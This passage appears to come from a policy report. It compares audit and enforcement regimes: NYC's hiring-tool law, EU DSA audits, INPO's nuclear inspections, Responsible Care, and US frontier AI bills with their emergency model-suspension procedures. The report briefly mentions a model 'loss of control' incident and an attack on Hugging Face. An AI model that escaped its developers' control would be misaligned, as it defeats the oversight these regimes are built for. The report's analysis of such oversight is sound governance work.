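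A frontier developer with a damaging audit report would be similarly tempted to withhold it. A duty to publish therefore needs an enforcer that notices when a report is missing.

### Two complaints in two years

New York City mostly waited for complaints. It received two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, say only that there were "very few". This is unsurprising because a rejected applicant rarely knows whether a program scored her application, let alone whether the employer should have had the program audited.

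The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement over those two years and called it ineffective in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

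The city had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public postings. Some may turn out not to be violations, but a gap this large suggests that the city's staff were not checking very carefully. According to DLA Piper, they had not used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

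The city's choice of companies also weakened its review. Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers that had already published audits, and the city took all 32 companies from those lists, so it could not find an employer that should have posted an audit but hadn't.

The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But with two complaints and a faulty hotline, it would have had little evidence either way. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

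Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could act without one and rarely did. The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, with algorithmic decisions among the priorities.

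### The EU's list

The EU's Digital Services Act sets its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designates each one, which must then have an independent audit at least once a year (Rijo 2026, *Explaining VLOP*). A company can contest its designation, but it can't quietly exempt itself from the audit, because anyone can compare the Commission's list with the published reports and see which are missing.

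In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine (Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will therefore need a yearly audit of ChatGPT in Europe. The auditor will check whether OpenAI meets duties such as limiting illegal content and protecting children, not whether it follows its Preparedness Framework.

Illinois falls somewhere between the two systems. Developers determine for themselves whether they exceed the thresholds for computing power and revenue, and outsiders may not be able to verify either figure. Google is clearly covered, but a missing report from a smaller developer near the thresholds could be as hard to interpret as a missing notice in New York. Illinois could largely avoid this problem by publishing a list of the developers it considers covered.

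Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires an auditor to give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timeframe, according to the text quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do. It can reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures.

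Under Article 42, the platform must publish the audit and its reply within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential material from the public version, but it must send the Commission the complete version, which Illinois doesn't require.

### What the auditors concluded

KPMG, which carried out some of the first audits, says 18 of the 19 platforms received a negative report. A platform could probably get one for a fairly small failure, because the auditors were checking so many duties. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations.

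The auditors gave much more favorable opinions on the most important duties, in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as harm to public health or civic debate. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reports that most platforms got a positive opinion on these duties, with or without comments, and that only X got any negative ones.

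Albert, who reviewed all 19 reports, argues that the auditors mostly checked paperwork. For example, a platform must assess a new feature's risks before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed. An auditor of an AI company could make the same mistake by recommending a clearer release policy without saying whether the latest release violated the existing one.

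The auditors had some excuse, since nobody had settled what an adequate risk assessment looks like. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some reports disclosed the compliance benchmarks that platforms had set for themselves, which at least lets readers see how lenient those benchmarks were. But the auditors generally described their methods and evidence too vaguely for readers to check their conclusions.

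In the second round, a year later, content moderation attracted more negative opinions than any other subject, according to KPMG.

### How X replaced its auditor

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. They belong to an industry group that advised auditors, in many cases, not to give a conclusion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the platform over it. The public therefore got no opinion on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handled systemic risks, though these were the platforms where there was most cause for concern. The group said the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared being sued if the Commission later contradicted them.

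FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, ignored this advice. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising contributed to systemic risks. X also claimed it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce that assessment.

X declined to implement FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. For the second round, it hired another accounting firm, BDO, which belongs to the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

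X had apparently met its formal obligations, since it commissioned an audit each year and explained why it rejected the recommendations. Changing auditors can be useful, and some EU rules on financial audits require it, but a platform has little to fear from criticism if it can replace a critical auditor with one likely to withhold judgement. The Commission could have prevented X from doing so by choosing the new auditor itself, as Gujarat's regulator now does by random assignment.

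Other platforms have kept their policies despite bad audit results. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the 2026 round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected that argument, and the public can read both sides.

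### Have audits led to fines?

Fines under the Digital Services Act had reached €870 million by December 2026, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). AliExpress accounts for €550 million, Temu for €200 million and X for €120 million. These fines are far larger than any New York City can impose on an employer, but the audits don't seem to have prompted them.

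The European Commission began investigating X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits were published. It fined X over transparency duties, not the systemic risks that FTI had criticised. AliExpress's first auditor withheld its opinion on systemic risks because the Commission was already investigating. *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* cites a mystery shopping exercise, in which shoppers bought products to see whether they were legal.

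The audits may still have helped the Commission's staff. Under the EU's audit rules, reproduced by Lexaris, audit findings can "meaningfully inform" supervision. But Albert points out that the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings, with audits as background at most.

The Commission could give the audits more force by publicly answering every negative opinion within a few months, saying whether it agreed and what it expected the platform to do. If it had endorsed FTI's findings in this way, X would have gained much less by changing auditors.

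## Industry bodies that police their members: nuclear power and chemicals

X could replace an auditor that had criticised it. An American nuclear operator would find it much harder to do this, because a single industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), inspects every commercial plant in the country, and the plants' insurer expects operators to belong to it. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, let American companies assess themselves for roughly its first 15 years. INPO, backed by a strict federal regulator, appears to have made plants safer. Early members of Responsible Care cut their toxic pollution no faster than other chemical companies.

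### How INPO inspects a plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and that December the operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They intended it to work alongside the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and it asks them to exceed the legal minimum that the NRC enforces.

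A later presidential commission studied INPO to see whether oil drillers could copy it, and described the inspections in *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011). At the time, INPO visited each of the 66 American sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that visit only. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took a week or two to write and review its report.

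Inspectors who work at similar plants are hard to fool, and they can take good ideas back to their own plants. INPO also matches industry salaries, which a government agency usually can't do. The operators fund INPO according to how many reactors they own.

INPO grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Every year its president gathers the operators' chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. At the dinner for the wider conference, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. Executives sometimes lend staff to a struggling company.

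The grades also affect insurance. Operators insure their plants against damage and lost power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that charges less for plants with top grades. No operator had tried to leave INPO by 2011. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover.

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal (2010). INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but how much is hard to tell because the NRC was overseeing the same plants and every operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. Running time is also a poor measure of safety, since a reactor can run without interruption even when its operators aren't paying attention.

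### Peach Bottom

This happened at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's chief executive, James Everett. They returned a year later, earlier than normal, and gave the plant a 5. In January 1986, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Everett that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". Pate recounted all this two years later in a letter to the company's board. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

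The regulator was giving similar warnings. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors and criticised the operators' complacency. INPO inspected again in October, saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make its control-room staff more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to the company's managers and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the regulator learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty. A week later the NRC ordered the company to shut down the plant's one running reactor within 36 hours. It found that operators had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, and that managers had known or should have known. The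 Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reports that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators were once all dozing at the same time.

In August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan that put most of the blame on the operators. Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC but that the improvements probably wouldn't last, because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. Like Pate, the NRC did not accept that the problems were confined to the plant. INPO inspected again in September and gave Peach Bottom another rating of 5. When its team presented its findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised the company.

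INPO then asked to see the company's internal investigation. The company refused at first, but in December it let one INPO manager read the file, which described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room. On 11 January 1988, Pate wrote to the board that the operators' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their posts, but apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He also asked Everett to show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

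Austin resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticisms became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. On 7 March the company announced that Everett would retire in April (NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence*, 1988), but he stayed on the board as chairman of its executive committee (Philadelphia Electric Company, 1988). The new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, told the NRC that the shutdown order had been necessary (NRC's *Meeting Summary*, 1988).

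The NRC let the plant restart after two years. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* puts the company's costs at about $250 million, including repairs, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine.

### What INPO could have done alone

The NRC's notice and Pate's own letter both trace the shutdown order to information the NRC received in March 1987, and Pate identifies the General Electric engineers as the source. This suggests that *Changing Business as Usual* is wrong to credit INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. Pate's chronology mentions no discovery of sleeping operators before March 1987, and INPO's last grade for the plant before the shutdown was better than its previous one.

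INPO had correctly identified weak supervision and low standards at Peach Bottom, but more than two years of pressing the company had not fixed them. Neither had the NRC's smaller fine. The insurer doesn't seem to have helped. It had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's reports on the plant, but Pate's letter records no action by it.

INPO was more effective after the shutdown, when it drew attention to the company's top managers. A board may find it easier to accept that its chief executive has failed when the criticism comes from an organisation run by other chief executives. But the company was also paying for replacement power while its reactors were idle. The directors could more easily have ignored Pate's letter if the reactors had still been running. INPO probably could not have closed the plant or forced out its leaders without the NRC.

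### The cost of secrecy

INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential. It told Congress's audit office, the GAO, that publication would make operators less candid and more defensive, and would encourage them to aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence (*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). This seems plausible, and a similar argument supports keeping the AI Office's dialogues with developers private. But Austin resigned only after INPO's criticisms became public, so the best-known example of INPO's influence may have depended partly on publicity.

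NRC inspectors could read INPO's reports at the plants but were instructed not to copy them or base regulatory action on them. The secrecy also reduced what the NRC told the public. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants when INPO sent operators its own warning. The NRC dropped its notice, which would have been public. GAO recommended that the NRC issue such notices regardless of what INPO had done.

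GAO found no evidence that, by 1991, the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one kind of special inspection from ten plants a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

A bad INPO grade can cost an operator money and embarrass its chief executive without the plant's neighbours hearing of it. INPO could publish just the grades, perhaps after a year's delay. Outsiders could then see whether poorly graded plants improved, and operators could still speak fairly freely to inspectors.

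### Responsible Care without inspectors

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and people tended to blame the whole industry for one company's accident.

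The association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

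King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless became cleaner more quickly than other companies. They used the government's records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release in each year, and measured how far each plant's releases were above or below that level.

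Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began. In the main analysis, they then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test relied on only the few companies that joined or left after 1990. There is therefore good reason to doubt that membership sped up improvement, and weaker reason to think it slowed improvement down. Members were still improving, and the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half.

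The study has other limits. King and Lenox had to estimate plant sizes for the earlier years, and members may have reported their pollution more carefully than non-members. Companies that join may also differ from others in ways the records don't show.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of company that joins. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They predicted membership partly from the characteristics of a company's other plants, which could affect its decision to join without directly changing pollution at the plant under study.

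They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. An earlier version by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger put the increase at 7% to 9% in several calculations, so the exact size is uncertain. The method also assumes that the other plants provide no information about how carefully the company manages this one, which may not be quite true.

Membership in an industry body could plausibly make pollution worse. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike. A polluter that joins gets some protection from criticism, so it has less reason to clean up.

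Results for accidents are more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that membership reduced them. This may be because an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while pollution mostly harms other people.

### Adding outside certification

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification compulsory from 2005. King and Lenox had argued that a programme like this needed informed outsiders who could impose real sanctions. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited their research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

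*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covers 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies between 1996 and 2010. It compares the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change among non-members. On average, certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. It might still have reduced them slightly, but serious accidents are so rare that a small reduction would be hard to detect.

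The certifiers mainly check management systems, as ISO certifiers do. Certification carries the penalty that King and Lenox thought necessary only if the association is willing to expel companies that fail.

According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits, and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Determining whether Responsible Care caused the reduction would require comparing members with non-members over the same years.

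### Would shared reputation bind AI companies?

When six AI companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, President Trump gave a reason to expect them to police each other. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, according to Scribner and colleagues. Nuclear operators reasoned similarly after Three Mile Island. Marvin Fertel, who led the industry's policy organisation, told Claims Journal that INPO helps ensure no operator does anything to "hurt the industry as a whole".

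AI companies have some of the same incentives. A disaster caused by one developer's model could lead to strict laws for every developer, and the public may not care much which company was responsible. Frontier developers are also few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, as the nuclear executives do.

Competition is the main obstacle to AI companies policing one another. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so an operator lost little by helping another run its reactors well. If OpenAI's customers leave after an accident, many will go to Anthropic or Google. An inspector on loan from Google would also learn valuable secrets inside OpenAI. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence partly to keep it from competitors, and would presumably be even less willing to show that evidence to a competitor's employee. *Changing Business as Usual* raised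 a similar concern about oil companies, whose drilling technology varies more than reactor designs do.

AI companies also don't face an American regulator like the NRC, which licenses every reactor and can close one within days. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, described the NRC as INPO's "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Without a regulator like that behind the group, an AI company that got a bad grade from its competitors could leave. The others might struggle to punish it, because competition law limits the penalties rivals can jointly impose.

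Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to share safety research and good practice, much as INPO circulates lessons between plants. To police its members as INPO does, the forum would also need inspectors with access to confidential records and a penalty that members could not avoid by resigning.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, largely solves the problem of members resigning, because most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to belong to it. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and the SEC oversees its work. An AI equivalent would need a law that made membership compulsory and gave a public agency similar authority over the body.

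The SEC also tried a voluntary approach in 2004, when it began a programme that left large investment banks to assess much of their own risk. *Changing Business as Usual* recounts that the SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices.

An AI body would also need to be separate from the industry's lobbyists. The oil spill commission rejected the American Petroleum Institute as a safety overseer because the institute had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. The American Chemistry Council has a similar conflict because it both runs Responsible Care and lobbies for its members.

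## Bills in the US Congress that combine a regulator with auditors

INPO's inspectors had a federal regulator behind them that could shut a reactor within days. The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress in late 2026, would give AI evaluators similar backing. The government would license evaluators, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model without court approval. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft under which evaluators would need no licence and the government would have to persuade a judge before stopping a model.

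### The FRONTIER Act and the bill of 29 September

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research group, writes that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

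On 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, one senator's objection blocked a bill on mandatory safety reviews, as any single objection can when senators try to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill was probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who two weeks earlier had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their act would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The FRONTIER Act, which was still in a House committee and so was not the blocked bill, would leave most testing to private evaluators.

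In September, Senate negotiators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

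### Who needs an evaluator

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous three years.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
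| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Retain a licensed evaluator |

The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois and checks whether a company followed its own framework. The federal auditor would also have the right to interview staff and examine systems, which the Illinois law doesn't mention.

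The licensed evaluator has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer with a lenient framework could pass the audit and still fail this assessment. But two competent evaluators could easily disagree about, for example, whether faster drug research outweighs a small chance of a pandemic.

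The evaluator reports at least every six months and sends each report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company can't ask for changes before officials see it. The company then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the evaluator has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. The bill does not itself require the company to adopt the recommendations. The public gets a redacted copy, and a state or federal attorney general who thinks the company has redacted too much can ask Commerce to review the redactions.

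The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident to include any loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. California's definition is narrower and may not cover the attack.

Penalties under the FRONTIER Act can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. In the earlier example of a $50 million gain from an early release, the maximum penalty would cancel the gain after 50 days.

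The bill has two weaknesses. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the computing threshold but not lower it as training methods improve. The duty to retain a licensed evaluator also does not start until a year after the Under Secretary has licensed one with capacity to take a client, so an administration that disliked the duty could probably delay it for years by licensing no evaluators.

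### State laws as the price

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law among the Act's targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue over violations of the federal rules. States would keep their general consumer laws, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue.

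In September a group of organisations including Consumer Reports and Encode wrote to Senate leaders with their minimum demands for a federal law (ARI, 2026): safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The FRONTIER Act largely meets the demand for audits but does not meet the demand for state freedom. It partly meets the demand for government standards, since the Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for company frameworks.

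### How an emergency order would work

An evaluator who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. "Catastrophic" means roughly what it does in California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. The Secretary can act without such a report, or ignore one.

The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which can suspend the model's development, sale or internal use. It requires only a preliminary judgement that the danger exists. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days. The company can request a hearing within the first ten days, and Commerce must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.

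To continue the suspension, the Secretary needs a written finding with reasons and evidence. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. The company cannot challenge the suspension in court until there is a final order, unless it argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. A judge can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because the judge would have decided differently.

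The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day, and someone who disobeys wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary has to publish final orders and notify Congress of every order within three days, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional ones. If the Secretary suspended a model that a company used only internally, the public might not hear about it for 45 days, or at all if the company fixed the fault in that time.

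### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026, and the company confirmed it was genuine (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). The 37-page draft is unfinished and leaves some of the penalties blank. It covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and requires an outside evaluation every 180 days (Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026)).

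Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own competence. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

The two texts use the same casualty and dollar thresholds to define a risk serious enough to stop a model. But under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court in Washington and make a case separate from the evaluator's. The court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. It would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public.

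Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects the main objections to the draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode notes that the court need not consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model running. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, which Calvin thinks probably makes it harder to restrict a model than it is now. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

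Anthropic had said in June that state rules should remain unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as its own proposal (Quartz (2026)). After the leak, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to rewrite the section on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz (2026)) reproduces his reply, in which Cimino said the new wording would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

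Cimino defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He compared the draft with laws under which courts deal urgently with workplace and chemical dangers. He accepted that the standard of proof couldn't be so high that the government never used the power.

Mowshowitz replied that some mistakes with frontier AI could be irreversible, so the government needs to stop the model before arguing the case. He also thought Cimino's comparison weakened the case for the draft, because in a workplace emergency a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has had notice. Anthropic could meet much of this criticism by copying that procedure, so that a judge could suspend a model within hours on the government's evidence and hear the company's side a few days later.

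### Amodei's outline

In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a more demanding law in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

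The wait would give evaluators time to examine one generation of models before developers use it to build the next. This is useful if AI research is speeding up as much as METR thinks, because a report issued every six months could arrive after developers have used the model it describes to build its successor.

The three designs would stop a model in different ways:

| Design | Who can stop a model | On what evidence | How fast |
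|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary judgement of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | Immediately, if the danger is urgent |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk, which the judge assesses afresh | Once the court has ruled |
| Amodei's outline | The government | Presumably the mandatory assessments and outside tests | Potentially before the company finishes training the model |

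### What licences and courts do to the balance of power

Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator can miss a danger and stay on the register, but it may lose the contract if it upsets the developer. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it approved proves inadequately safe, unless the evaluator shows that it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives evaluators a strong reason to report faults in writing. However, a developer could still choose the most lenient firm on the licensed list. Gujarat prevented this by assigning auditors at random.

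Licensing also makes evaluators depend on the government. An Under Secretary could refuse a licence to an organisation that had embarrassed the administration. The FRONTIER Act protects licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which makes the licence matter even more and means that people harmed by a careless assessment could rarely sue the evaluator.

Requiring court approval shifts the risk of delay from the company to the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model can be shut off while the two sides argue, so a company that did nothing wrong could lose 45 days of sales. Anthropic's draft keeps the model on, which leaves the public exposed to the risk until the judge rules. The developer also has the best evidence and many of the best experts, so it benefits from a hearing in which the judge gives no special weight to the government's technical judgement.

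Anthropic has some reason to fear arbitrary orders. Earlier in 2026 the government intervened over its Fable 5 model in what Mowshowitz calls a "terrible ad hoc fashion". Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that under the administration's stated policy, Anthropic should have felt free to release Fable without explicit approval. The FRONTIER Act addresses this kind of problem by making its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That would help a company facing an improvised order, but it would be less help against a hostile Secretary who followed the procedure. It would also leave no other federal official able to act if the Secretary ignored a real danger.

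### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually describes a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Critics of AI regulation often use it to mean that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *Reason* made this argument in 2025, predicting that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got the regulation he wanted.

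The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say they designed it to avoid this. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said it focused on only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The spending thresholds support his claim, since a start-up that has not spent $1 billion on AI would need neither an auditor nor a licensed evaluator. Amodei's proposed wait would also slow Anthropic, though a rule that slowed every developer equally could help the leaders stay ahead.

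The leaked October draft is better evidence of self-interest than the November plan because it would let Anthropic choose and pay an unlicensed evaluator, keep selling a disputed model until a judge ruled, and avoid several state laws. Sacks objects to rules that would burden Anthropic's competitors, whereas the safety advocates think the draft would burden Anthropic too little.

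## The cases compared: one breach followed through each system

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. If that doesn't change, a developer that breaks its safety code in 2028 will face the EU's regulator, a few state laws, private certifiers and whichever auditors it has agreed to let in. An invented example shows that the speed of the response and the penalties for the same breach would differ greatly among them.

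### The missing filter

A California developer has published a safety framework with this promise: "Before we release any model that could help someone make a pathogen, a separate filter will check every answer and block that help." On 1 February 2028 it releases such a model. The filter runs in the company's own app, but not in the version that other businesses build products on, because it slows answers too much there. The engineers need another month to fix this, and an executive decides not to wait. The company states in its transparency report that the release met every requirement of the framework. On 1 March it quietly switches on the missing filter.

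Some assumptions make this simpler than a real case would be:

- The promise is clear, so nobody can argue about its meaning as OpenAI and the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex.
- Nobody uses the model to cause harm in February.
- The developer sells in Illinois and the EU, has signed the EU's code of practice and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.
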